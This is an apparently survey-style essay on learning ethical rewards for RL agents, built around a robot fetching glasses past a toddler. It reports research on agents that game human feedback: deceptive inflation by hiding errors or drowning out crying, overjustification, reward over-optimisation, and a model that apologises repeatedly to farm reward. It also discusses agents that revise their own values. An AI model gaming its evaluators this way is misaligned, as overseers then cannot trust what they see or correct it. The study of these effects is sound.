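The woman on the sofa can't see the corridor, but she knows when her glasses arrive and whether she heard crying. Suppose she scores a collision with the child at −10 and a clean pass at 0, and thinks there is a 10% chance of a collision when she hears nothing. She then gives every silent delivery a score of −1.

This gives the robot two bad incentives. A collision earns −10 if she hears the crying but −1 if the robot plays music loudly enough to cover it, so training favours playing the music. A clean pass earns −1 when it should earn 0. If the robot makes her watch a video of each clean pass, which wastes time she values at 0.5, the robot earns −0.5 instead. Training therefore also favours showing the video, even though she would be better off without it.

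Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) name both kinds of behaviour in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Deceptive inflation makes people overestimate the agent's performance more, which raises its apparent reward. Overjustification makes them underestimate its performance less, but lowers the true reward. They prove that ordinary RLHF rewards the policy that looks best to the teacher if what she sees is fully determined by what happens. When that policy isn't truly optimal, and no truly optimal policy looks as good, the favoured policy must show at least one of the two behaviours, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

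The paper's two examples involve installing software. In the first, the agent can suppress error messages, and the human evaluator sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. An evaluator who doesn't suspect a hidden failure strongly enough will reward the agent for hiding errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message by default. An evaluator who is too suspicious of silence will reward the agent for filling the log with details that nobody wants to read. A teacher therefore can't safely adopt either trust or suspicion as a general policy.

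One response is to tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator could see and what she would have believed. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. The adapted method found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF missed it, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, the feedback contained too little information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so comparing logs cannot reveal any difference in how the evaluator would score the two settings. Real teachers' beliefs are also much harder to specify than a simulated evaluator's.

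### Training hard against a learned reward

Even if the teachers see everything and judge well, training moves the agent towards whatever behaviour the reward model scores highest, and some of the highest scores are mistakes. Suppose many behaviours are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picks the highest-scoring of 10 behaviours, the score is too high by about 1.5 on average, and if it picks from 1,000, by about 3.2. Choosing from more behaviours therefore leads to larger errors, even if the reward model is just as accurate. In practice the model is likely to become less accurate too, because the agent moves towards behaviour unlike anything the teachers compared.

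This result is usually called over-optimisation. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the learned score almost always improves, while performance by the true standard improves for a time and then often declines. The true standard is hard to measure with people, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a substitute in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the teachers and a smaller model learns from its choices. They found that a larger learned model and more data reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it.

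*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case close to ethics, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The agent kept apologising to collect the reward, and training collapsed. A model could easily learn this pattern from sincere feedback, because people do often approve of an apology, but they would not want a robot that repeatedly runs into the child and apologises each time.

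### Asking the teachers again

Teachers who watch the apologising robot can rate it lower, and engineers can retrain the reward model on the teachers' new choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats this kind of revision as part of what distinguishes RLHF from ordinary reinforcement learning, since people refine the objective while the agent learns.

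Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much repeated feedback helps by training a small language model for four rounds. In each round the agent responded to 1,000 instructions, a gold model compared the responses, a new reward model learned from the comparisons, and the agent trained against it. After one round, an agent that had moved far from its starting point scored below zero on the gold model, but agents in later rounds that restarted from the original model stayed above zero. Reward models did best when they learned from every round's comparisons, not only the latest.

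The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Agents that resumed training from an over-optimised policy, which had learned to exploit the old reward model, often failed to recover even with a newer one. Starting again from the original policy was reliable.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, asked how much expert feedback the corrections require. They are interested in subjects with few good judges, such as moral philosophy, but ran their tests on short stories and plans for AI alignment experiments. A stronger language model stood in for the expert. It commented in detail on the agent's latest work and scored it, and the researchers used the comments and scores to update the reward model at intervals during training.

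The researchers compared each method with an agent trained directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. Training against a reward model that never received expert feedback achieved 8% of that agent's improvement on stories and 39% on research plans. Fine-tuning the reward model on the expert's fresh comments achieved about 80% of the improvement on stories with up to 20 times fewer samples, and all of it with a third of the samples. On research plans, it achieved the full improvement with a tenth of the samples. Putting the feedback into the reward model's instructions, without fine-tuning, achieved at most about 35% of the improvement on either task.

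The comments mattered more than the scores. A reward model trained only on scores became over-optimised within 200 training steps after every update. One trained only on comments did as well as one trained on both. If this holds for human teachers, a father who explains why the robot should keep away from his child would teach it more than one who just marks its behaviour out of ten. But Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model whose preferences are probably simpler than a person's.

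*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* tries to update the reward model without waiting for new judgements. It gives the reward model access to the agent's internal states, which change as the agent learns, so that the scores can adapt during training. This is meant to stop the agent from exploiting one fixed pattern. The internal states show how the agent has changed, but the reward model can't use them to learn opinions that the teachers have never expressed.

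All of these experiments update the reward during training. When a robot is already working in the house, the new behaviour happens around a real child, and somebody has to notice it before the reward function can change. More feedback won't help if the teacher can't see the behaviour. Lang and colleagues' proof already assumes unlimited comparisons, so the woman on the sofa could judge deliveries for years and still reward the robot for playing music over the crying.

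## How is the ethical reward combined with the agent's task?

A robot that has learned how much a family minds it passing close to their child still has to fetch the glasses. The simplest way to make it take both into account is to add the ethical reward to the task reward. In the corridor example, an ethical reward of −5 made the robot go through the dining room instead, but −2 was not enough. Engineers call adding an extra reward "reward shaping" and mostly use it to speed up learning, because an agent rewarded only when it delivers the glasses gets no guidance along the way.

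### An extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers who only want faster learning don't want to change what the agent finally does. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of extra reward is always safe in this sense. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the robot is to the glasses. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the extra reward

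γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) and every later term appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, as long as the potentials are bounded and any final state has a potential of zero. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

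Suppose a designer tries to teach the robot ethics this way, with a potential of −5 for the spot beside the toddler and 0 everywhere else. With γ at 0.9, the robot receives a reward of −4.5 for moving to that spot. It receives 5 for leaving one step later, which discounting reduces to 4.5. The two rewards cancel, so the robot squeezes past the child as before.

If the best policy for the task is unethical, the extra reward has to make a different policy the best one, so it can't be based on a potential. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward not based on a potential changes the best policy in at least one possible environment, though that may not be the robot's environment. The −2 for squeezing past the child isn't based on a potential, but it is too small to keep the robot out of the corridor.

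### Taking the extra reward from ordinary behaviour

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin propose deriving the extra reward from records of ordinary human behavior. The people recorded don't have to be doing the agent's job. For a supermarket robot, a designer could record people shopping or wandering around any commercial district. Wu and Lin assume that most people behave ethically whatever their goal, and they limit the method to ethical matters that don't depend on the task, such as helping someone who is injured.

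Their method, ethics shaping, works as follows:

1. The designer collects records of which action people took in each state. Each record counts as a vote for that action.
2. A formula turns the votes into a human policy, Pr_H(a), which is the probability that a person would take action a in that state.
3. The agent's own estimates of what each action is worth give a second set of probabilities, Pr_Q(a).
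4. The algorithm measures how far apart the two sets are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. This is zero when they are identical and grows as they separate.
5. The agent receives its task reward plus an extra reward H for the action it took.

The extra reward is

- H = −cₙ × D, if the agent is more likely than people to take the action and people take it with a probability below a small threshold τₙ
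- H = +cₚ × D, if the agent is less likely than people to take the action and people take it with a probability above a high threshold τₚ
- H = 0 otherwise

The agent receives a penalty for doing things that people hardly ever do, such as cutting in line, and a bonus for doing things that they nearly always do. The designer chooses cₙ and cₚ, which set how much each kind of lapse counts relative to the task.

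Wu and Lin tested the method in three simulations. In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid with 16 babies on it, five of them crying. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts the baby, and moving onto a crying baby's square comforts it, but the task reward doesn't include either effect. With ethics shaping, the robot crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than it did without shaping, and it took about as long to learn. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because it could plan a route to reach them.

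This was a fairly easy test. The grid has 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, which all earn the same task reward, so the robot may have been able to treat the babies better at little or no cost. (A potential-based reward couldn't have helped even here, because it leaves tied policies tied.)

In the other two simulations, ethical behavior competed more with the task. In the first, a car received a reward of −20 for a collision and 0.5 for driving straight, on a road where injured cats, standing in for people hurt in accidents, lay in some of the lanes. Ethics shaping significantly reduced the number of cats the car hit, with no significant change in collisions or total reward. In the second, the car could pick up elderly people with dementia who had wandered into traffic. With ethics shaping, it rescued many more of them but received slightly less task reward.

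### Is common behaviour ethical?

Wu and Lin's experiments can't show whether records of real human behavior contain the right ethical rules, because no people took part. The researchers generated the "human" records from random movements that followed ethical rules. In Grab a Milk, for example, the simulated people avoided quiet babies and comforted nearby crying ones with a probability of 0.95. The results show that an agent can learn an ethical rule that the records contain.

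The formula for the human policy also makes the assumption riskier than it sounds. It is

Pr_H(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

Here Δ(a) is the number of votes for action a, minus the average for that state. C is the designer's confidence in each vote, which Wu and Lin set to 0.95. The formula assumes that only one action is right in each state. Suppose that 51 of 100 people go round the toddler and 49 squeeze past, so that Δ is 1 for going round and −1 for squeezing past. The ratio of the two probabilities is then (0.95/0.05)², or 361 to 1, so the human policy goes round with a probability of 0.997, although only 51 of the 100 people did.

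If two people in a hurry had acted differently, the count would be 51 to 49 against going round the child. The human policy would then assign going round a probability of 0.003. With a threshold τₙ of 0.01, the robot would lose reward for keeping away from the child.

Ethics shaping also can't distinguish rare cruelty from rare kindness. If most people walk past a man who has collapsed on the pavement, the method penalizes a robot that stops to help, because people rarely do so. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, object more generally that watching people may align an agent with human habits without making it ethical. Wu and Lin's restriction to universal guidelines would reduce the problem, but a person has to decide which records concern such guidelines, which is work the method was supposed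 to save designers.

### Switching between two policies

A designer can also train one policy for the task and another for good conduct, and let a third program choose between them at every step, instead of adding rewards. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) tried this with Pac-Man in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. In the game, Pac-Man eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. After he eats one of two special capsules, the ghosts are "scared" for a while, and he can eat them for extra points. The researchers' ethical constraint was that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, and the agent had to learn this from examples.

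The examples came from another program, which the researchers had trained with an extra penalty of 1,000 for each ghost it ate. They made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error. Inverse reinforcement learning on 100 of its games produced a weight for each of four events:

| Event | Reward in the game | Demonstrator's reward | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +10 | +0.00284 |
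| Winning | +500 | +500 | +0.05507 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | −800 | −0.97059 |
| Losing | −500 | −500 | −0.23434 |

The large negative weight for eating a ghost shows that the agent learned the constraint, but the proportions are wrong. Eating a ghost is about four times as bad as losing in the learned function, compared with 1.6 times in the demonstrator's reward. A win offsets only about 6% of the penalty for eating a ghost in the learned function, compared with more than half in the demonstrator's reward. These errors may not hurt an agent that only imitates what it saw, but they matter more when a designer trades the learned reward off against another one.

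A policy trained on the learned weights averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The maximum score without eating ghosts was 1,370. A policy trained on the game's own rewards averaged 1,675.86 points.

The program that chooses between them is a contextual bandit, which is a learner that looks at the current situation, picks one of several options and learns from the reward that follows. Noothigattu and colleagues call it the orchestrator. Its reward at each step is

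λ × (learned reward + discounted future value by the learned reward) + (1 − λ) × (game reward + discounted future value by the game reward)

The user sets λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the orchestrator always plays for points, and at 1 it always follows the constraint. The researchers found that the agent ate many ghosts with λ at 0.215 or below and almost none above 0.22. They had rescaled the learned weights to about the size of the game's, which made eating a ghost worth roughly −930, against +200 in the game. By a rough calculation, the two would balance at a λ of about 0.18 if nothing else counted, which suggests why the behavior changed at a similar value.

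For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to follow the constraint whenever any ghost was scared and to play for points the rest of the time. An observer can see which policy the agent is using at each moment, which isn't possible with a single combined reward. But the researchers made the switch easy to learn by giving the orchestrator only one feature of the game, the distance to the nearest scared ghost. For the household robot, that would be like supplying only the distance to the nearest toddler, so someone would already have decided where ethics matters.

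Knoks and Slavkovik object in *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* that this agent has no moral reward function. The learned weights mix rewards for eating dots and winning with the intended penalty for eating ghosts, so they give no principled basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral. The objection is right about the weights, since losing at Pac-Man is not morally wrong. The mixing also matters in practice, because a user who raises λ to make the agent more ethical also gives more weight to the demonstrator's way of playing the game.

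### An ethical weight that is just large enough

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep the two rewards separate until the last step. They decide in advance that ethics comes first in any conflict, and they use the task reward only to choose among the ethical policies. They then have to find a weight that guarantees this, a problem they call ethical embedding.

Their ethical reward has two parts, both written by the designer. The agent loses 1 each time it violates a norm, and it gains up to 1 for a praiseworthy action, even one that no norm requires. A policy counts as ethical if it never violates a norm and earns as much praise as any policy could. The agent then trains on a single reward:

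task reward + w × ethical reward

The designer looks for the smallest w at which every best policy is ethical and does the task as well as any ethical policy can.

In the corridor, the simplest case, suppose a norm forbids the robot from squeezing past the child. If the robot does so at step 2, its reward falls by 1, or by 0.81 after discounting.

| Route | Task return | Ethical return | Combined return |
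|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6.56 | −0.81 | 6.56 − 0.81w |
| Dining room | 4.30 | 0 | 4.30 |

The dining room is better when w is greater than (6.56 − 4.30)/0.81, or about 2.8, the penalty at which the robot's choice changed in the first section. In general, the weight has to exceed the task return the agent gives up divided by the ethical return it gains. If the glasses were worth 20 instead of 10, this threshold would double to about 5.6. The weight therefore reflects how much the robot stands to gain by squeezing past a child, not how bad it is to do so.

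With more than two policies, the algorithm first finds every policy that is best for some value of w. It then takes the two with the highest ethical returns and calculates where the first overtakes the second. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with the public civility game, in which an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. It earns 20 on arrival and loses 1 for each other step. Hitting the other agent has an ethical reward of −1, and using the bin has one of +1. Three policies are each best for some range of weights:

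| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Only avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The researchers set w to 7.1, and an ordinary learning algorithm learned to use the bin within 1,500 attempts. A designer who had guessed 6 would have got an agent that never hits anyone but doesn't always use the bin. The paper later prints the weight as 0.71, but according to its table, that weight would produce the first policy.

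Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight always exists if the environment is finite and at least one ethical policy is possible. An infinite environment may have no such weight. Suppose the robot can pass at any distance, and that coming closer by an amount x saves time worth x but does harm worth x². The combined reward x − wx² is highest at x = 1/(2w), so the robot passes a little closer than it should whatever the weight, although a large weight makes the difference tiny. The second condition excludes dilemmas in which every option violates some norm.

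The guarantee also depends on how accurate the ethical reward is. In the paper, a designer writes that reward, but the same calculation would work with one learned from teachers. If the learned reward contained a mistake, the embedding would make the agent act on the mistake, however much worse it did at its task as a result.

### Several values in a fixed order

People hold several values, and a single ethical reward can hide conflicts between them. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend the embedding to several values, each with its own reward. The values have a fixed order. The agent finds the policies that do best by the first value, uses the second to choose among them, and so on. In the paper's example, an autonomous vehicle has the values of safety, comfort and achievement,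 with achievement standing for the vehicle's own task. The vehicle learned different behaviour for different orderings of these values.

Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this design to the Pac-Man one because separate rewards leave room for different kinds of moral reason, but they doubt that achievement is a moral value. Achievement can never rank first, but it can rank second. If it ranks above comfort, the vehicle gives up its passengers' comfort whenever that helps it do its task better. Knoks and Slavkovik count this as training the agent to behave immorally some of the time. That seems too strong for a bumpy ride that the passengers would accept in order to arrive sooner, but it is fair if achievement ranks above a value such as honesty.

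### Weights, priorities and limits compared

Suppose the robot can also crawl slowly past the child. The scores below leave out discounting, and the harm score combines the risk of a fall with how much the robot frightens the child.

| Option | Task score | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past quickly | 10 | 10 |
| Crawl past | 7 | 4 |
| Go round | 6 | 0 |

A weighted sum subtracts w times the harm from the task score. Squeezing past scores highest if w is below 0.4, and going round scores highest if w is above 0.4. Crawling past never scores highest, because it beats squeezing past only if w is above 0.5 and beats going round only if w is below 0.25. Yet a reasonable parent might choose it, and neither of the other options is better on both task score and harm. Some sensible compromises, like this one, are not the best policy under any set of weights. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon describe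 the same problem in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* for a self-driving car that balances speed against comfort.

Strict priority for ethics picks going round, because it does no harm. It would also do so if the dining room took an hour.

Under a hard constraint, the agent maximises the task score while keeping harm within a limit. With a limit of 5, the robot crawls past. A constraint can therefore select the compromise that no weight selects, but it doesn't reward reducing harm further below the limit. If another route had a task score of 6.9 and a harm of 1, the robot would still crawl past for the extra 0.1 in task score. If a second child sat down in the dining room and every option exceeded the limit, the constraint alone wouldn't determine what the robot should do, whereas strict priority would still select the least harmful option.

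The best policy also depends on whether the limit applies to each trip or to the average. A robot that squeezes past on half of its trips and goes round on the others has an average task score of 8 and an average harm of exactly 5. That beats crawling past every time, but the robot frightens the child on half of its trips. Deschamps and colleagues note that random policies can outperform predictable ones in some environments, but that using them can be ethically questionable where people need strong guarantees, as in medical treatment.

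Now suppose the woman is having an asthma attack and needs her inhaler. The routes and the harms are the same, but the task scores are ten times as high.

| Rule | Fetching glasses | Fetching an inhaler |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 1 | Go round | Squeeze past |
| Strict priority for ethics | Go round | Go round |
| Limit of 5 on each trip | Crawl past | Crawl past |

The robot responds to the emergency only under the weighted sum. An ethical embedding would remove that response, because it would raise the weight above 4 so that the robot still goes round. The designer is wrong to treat the woman's breathing as part of the task, because her health is also a moral reason and belongs in the ethical reward.

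Moving it there doesn't stop a fixed order of values from giving wrong answers. If the child's safety always ranks above the woman's health, the robot takes the slow route to avoid a small risk to the child, even when it is carrying her inhaler. If her health always ranks first, the robot rushes past him even when it is carrying only a vitamin tablet. Knoks and Slavkovik make this objection to the 2026 method with an example from the philosopher Peter Singer. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner sees a child drowning. The child's welfare outweighs the promise here, but a promise may outweigh someone's welfare in other situations, so no single order of the two is always right.

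A weighted sum can meet part of this objection. Drowning is a far greater loss of welfare than a scraped knee, so the same weights could favour the child in the first case and the promise in the second. But fixed weights assume that a given amount of harm always counts the same against a given benefit. If the toddler has just come home from an operation, or if his father has asked the robot to keep away from him today, the same pass may count for much more. The designer can include such facts in the state and let the ethical reward depend on them, but somebody then has to judge how much each one matters.

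## Why does the agent need human teachers?

Outcomes can teach the robot how often a toddler falls, but not how bad a fall is. The argument for human teachers starts from that gap and has four steps:

1. The agent observes facts about what happens and what its actions cause.
2. Facts alone don't determine which outcomes are good or which acts the agent must not do.
3. The standard for judging them therefore has to come from outside the environment.
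4. People are the available source of such a standard.

The second step applies the is-ought problem to reward. David Hume argued that a conclusion about what ought to be never follows from premises about what is without a further assumption. In reinforcement learning, the agent's predictions correspond to "is" and its reward function to "ought". Two robots could predict everything in the house equally well and still take different routes, because one loses 5 points of reward for squeezing past the child and the other loses none. Watching the corridor for longer would not show that either robot had made a mistake.

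### Testing the steps

The third step sounds odd because teachers are part of the environment. The robot's microphone picks up the father's shout in the same way as the noise of the washing machine. The shout is evidence about the ethical reward function only because the designer specified how likely a shout is under each candidate function. If the designer had treated shouting as applause, the robot would have learned from the same recordings to squeeze past. "Outside the environment" therefore means that something besides the recorded sounds has to connect them to the reward.

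Animals are a harder case, because evolution made newborns dislike pain without any teacher. But natural selection favours whatever helps animals to reproduce, which is not an ethical standard. An engineer who bred robots in a similar way would have to decide which ones to keep, so the ethical standard would still come from a person.

Critics also object to the second step. If the woman promised the father that her robot would stay out of the corridor, it seems to follow from this alone that she ought to keep it out. The inference relies, though, on a rule that people ought to keep their promises. One could reply that the rule is part of what "promise" means, so anyone who calls her words a promise has already accepted it. But the robot could record what she said and what the father now expects without classing her words as a promise, and its predictions would be just as good. Even if the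 word did imply the obligation, the robot would still need a way to weigh a promise against an urgent need for an inhaler.

Other philosophers identify goodness with something in nature, such as the absence of suffering. On their view, an agent that measures suffering is measuring how bad things are. But the agent can't learn from these measurements that it should minimise suffering rather than the number of steps to the sofa. Somebody has to choose which quantity goes in the reward function.

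The fourth step is the weakest. Even if the standard has to come from somewhere else, it might come from a moral theory, from the agent's own reasoning or from moral truths that don't depend on people. The agent might also seem able to learn its standard just by watching people, since what they value is a fact about them.

### One behaviour, many sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this shortcut also needs an extra assumption. They explain a person's behaviour by two things that nobody can observe directly. One is her reward function, R. The other is her planner, p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An explanation fits her policy π if

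p(R) = π

The robot can observe π, but it has to work out both p and R. For any reward function, a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π makes the equation true.

For example, suppose the toddler is in the corridor every time the woman walks through the house. She goes round him when her phone is silent and squeezes past him when it is ringing. The robot has watched her long enough to predict her perfectly. At least five explanations fit her behaviour. The last two columns show what a robot would do if it served the values in each.

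| What she values | How she chooses | Robot's route, phone silent | Robot's route, phone ringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping away from the child | By her values, but a ringing phone makes her rush | Go round | Go round |
| Exactly what she does each time | Perfectly, by her values | Go round | Squeeze past |
| Nothing | Out of habit, whatever she values | Either | Either |
| The opposite of what she does each time | Always picks what she values least | Squeeze past | Go round |
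| Getting close to the child | Against her values, but a ringing phone makes her rush | Squeeze past | Squeeze past |

Most people would give the first explanation, but further demonstrations can't confirm it, because all five explanations predict the same behaviour. Demonstrations could, however, distinguish avoiding the child from avoiding his toys.

The formula for a teacher's choices has the same gap. If the woman prefers going round 88% of the time, the robot can explain this with a reliability parameter β of 1 and a reward for going round that is 2 higher than for the alternative. A β of −1 and a reward 2 lower fit equally well, because the two minus signs cancel. Engineers normally assume that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they value.

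Caution alone can't protect the robot from a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier proof that, whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Suppose the right route scores 1, the wrong one scores −1, and the robot has no idea which is which. If it picks one, it could score 2 less than the best choice. Tossing a coin reduces that loss to 1 on average, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

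### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference would help, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the woman's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The second, third and fourth rows of the table come close to that minimum, because each can be written by copying the behaviour and adding a short instruction, such as "she wants whatever she does". The fifth row needs only the program for the first row plus two minus signs. A preference for short programs therefore gives the robot almost no reason to favour the explanation that the woman is kind and gets distracted over the explanation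 that she is cruel and nearly always fails to get what she wants.

This result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single symbol. The proof covers languages that can express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a real person's behaviour is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment they describe, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers changed how much the participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation would only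 be as short as the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity still wouldn't favour it.

### Assumptions that make inference possible

The robot can learn from the woman if it starts with assumptions about which reward functions are likely or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. If her phone is usually silent, and the designer assumes that she usually does better by her own values than she would by choosing at random, the designer can rule out the last three rows of the table.

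The first two rows remain, and the designer needs a further assumption to choose between them. If the designer assumes that the person's mistakes are random, the robot will conclude that she wants to squeeze past whenever the phone rings, because she does it every time. If the designer instead assumes that a ringing phone distracts people, the robot will treat squeezing past as an error.

The designer could also let her explain herself. She might say afterwards, "I shouldn't have rushed past him like that." The robot can count this remark as evidence about her values if the designer has assumed that such remarks are usually sincere and correct. Without that assumption, the remark is just more of her behavior, and all five explanations can be extended to cover it.

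People make judgements like these all the time, and they often agree on whether someone else has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few of these assumptions would be enough for an agent to learn the rest from data. Their result therefore doesn't show that learning values from people is hopeless, or that a teacher has to correct every inference.

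### Writing a moral theory into the reward

A designer can avoid inferring values from behaviour by choosing a moral theory and writing it down as a reward function. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this for an agent built on a large language model, without human feedback. The agent repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

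The researchers wrote one reward for deontology, which judges acts by duties, and another for utilitarianism, which judges them by total welfare. The deontological reward penalises the agent for defecting against a player who cooperated on the previous move. The utilitarian reward is the sum of the two players' payoffs.

The two rewards can lead to different behaviour. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Against someone who always defects, cooperating produces a total of 4 and defecting produces a total of 2. The utilitarian reward is therefore higher for cooperating, even though the agent gets nothing. The deontological reward is 0 for either move, because the other player never cooperated. An agent with the deontological reward will defect if the designer also rewards it for its own payoff.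 The payoffs don't determine which agent is behaving better.

*MoralReason* (2025) describes a training method for language models that can also teach more than one ethical theory. Training a model towards deontology raised its score for deontological decisions from about 0.21 to 0.66 on dilemmas outside its training set. Training towards utilitarianism also worked, but virtue ethics, which judges conduct by traits of character such as honesty, remained a challenge. The successful cases are evidence that a model can apply a theory to new dilemmas. But since the same method produced both a deontological and a utilitarian model, the choice between the theories must have come from outside the method.

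Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues separate the ethical problem of choosing which theory to encode from the technical problem of encoding it, and concentrate on the technical one. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) likewise leave open who should decide which values an agent follows, and treat the values as ones a user could replace. Whoever chooses the values teaches the agent by stating a rule, even if she never watches it act.

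This reply arguably stretches the word "teacher", since writing one formula is different in practice from answering thousands of comparisons. A formula takes less effort to use, and other people can inspect and dispute it. The reply refutes only the claim that a written theory removes the need for a human standard.

A designer who picks a theory also has more to judge than in the prisoner's dilemma, because the game gives both players' payoffs as numbers and no such numbers exist for the corridor. The designer of a utilitarian robot would still have to decide how much a toddler's fright counts against someone's wait for their glasses, and the designer of a deontological robot would have to decide how near is too near.

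The agent may also follow the written reward without doing what the theory requires. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) discusses this problem for an agent that learns its obligations from a human "moral judge". The paper considers deriving the reward from a logical formula, which would probably make it harder to exploit, but the formula might still not match what the judge meant.

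In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, who ran the prisoner's dilemma experiments, describe rewards defined by formulas as simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to different users' preferences. They suggest combining these rewards with reward models learned from people.

### Letting the agent revise its own values

The AI researcher Campolo objects to fixed moral rewards for a different reason. An agent that follows its designer's moral rules perfectly still acts on the designer's understanding of good and bad and has none of its own, so it will repeat any moral mistake the designer made. Campolo proposes building "free agents", which form their own evaluations by reasoning. In Campolo's view, a free agent built 500 years ago could have pointed out that witch-hunts were wrong.

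A free agent learns how its actions change the world. It also has an evaluation, which assigns a number to each state of the world it knows about, and it tends to move towards states with higher numbers. It learns "mental actions", such as recalling something or comparing two plans, because these help it with ordinary tasks. From time to time, it applies the same reasoning to the evaluation and changes the numbers. In one version, engineers ask a language model what training objective would produce a more ethical model, then train a new model on that objective.

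The designer still chooses the first evaluation, and each revision depends partly on the one before, so one critic regards the starting point as central. Another objects that the proposal only replaces the problem of finding a safe reward function with that of finding a safe process for revising one. Campolo expects agents with different starting points to agree to some extent, but says only experiments can show how much.

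Consistency is a plausible principle for the agent to learn, but it isn't enough on its own. Suppose a free agent's evaluation gives the woman's distress a score of −5 and the child's distress a score of 0. The agent notices that the two cases are alike and concludes that it should score them equally. It could lower the child's score to −5 or raise the woman's to 0. Both revisions are consistent, but only the first produces an agent that takes care around people. To prefer that revision, the agent also needs the premise that distress is bad.

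Campolo argues for that premise from experience. If you were going to suffer badly unless you pressed a button, and pressing it had no downside, you would press it. Now suppose that a stranger would suffer instead, and that you would feel neither guilt nor pity if you did nothing. Campolo expects most people would still press the button, and thinks that any conscious agent with enough knowledge would do the same, because suffering seems important no matter who feels it.

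This may describe how people come to care about strangers, but the people who press the button grew up among others who taught them to care. The argument also applies only to agents that can feel good or bad. A robot that fetches glasses may feel nothing, in which case it would have no suffering of its own to generalise from.

Language models seem a natural place to try the idea, since they can already discuss ethics at length. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, written by a moral and political philosopher, calls them "preternaturally capable at normative reasoning of a certain kind". *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) gives reasons for doubt, citing earlier findings that a model's verdicts on moral dilemmas typically vary from one sample to the next, and that superficial changes to the question make them even less stable. An agent that used such verdicts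 to revise its values might end up with different values each time. Besides, language models learned to discuss ethics from human writing, so a free agent built on one would already have had many human teachers.

### Could an able reasoner discover what is right?

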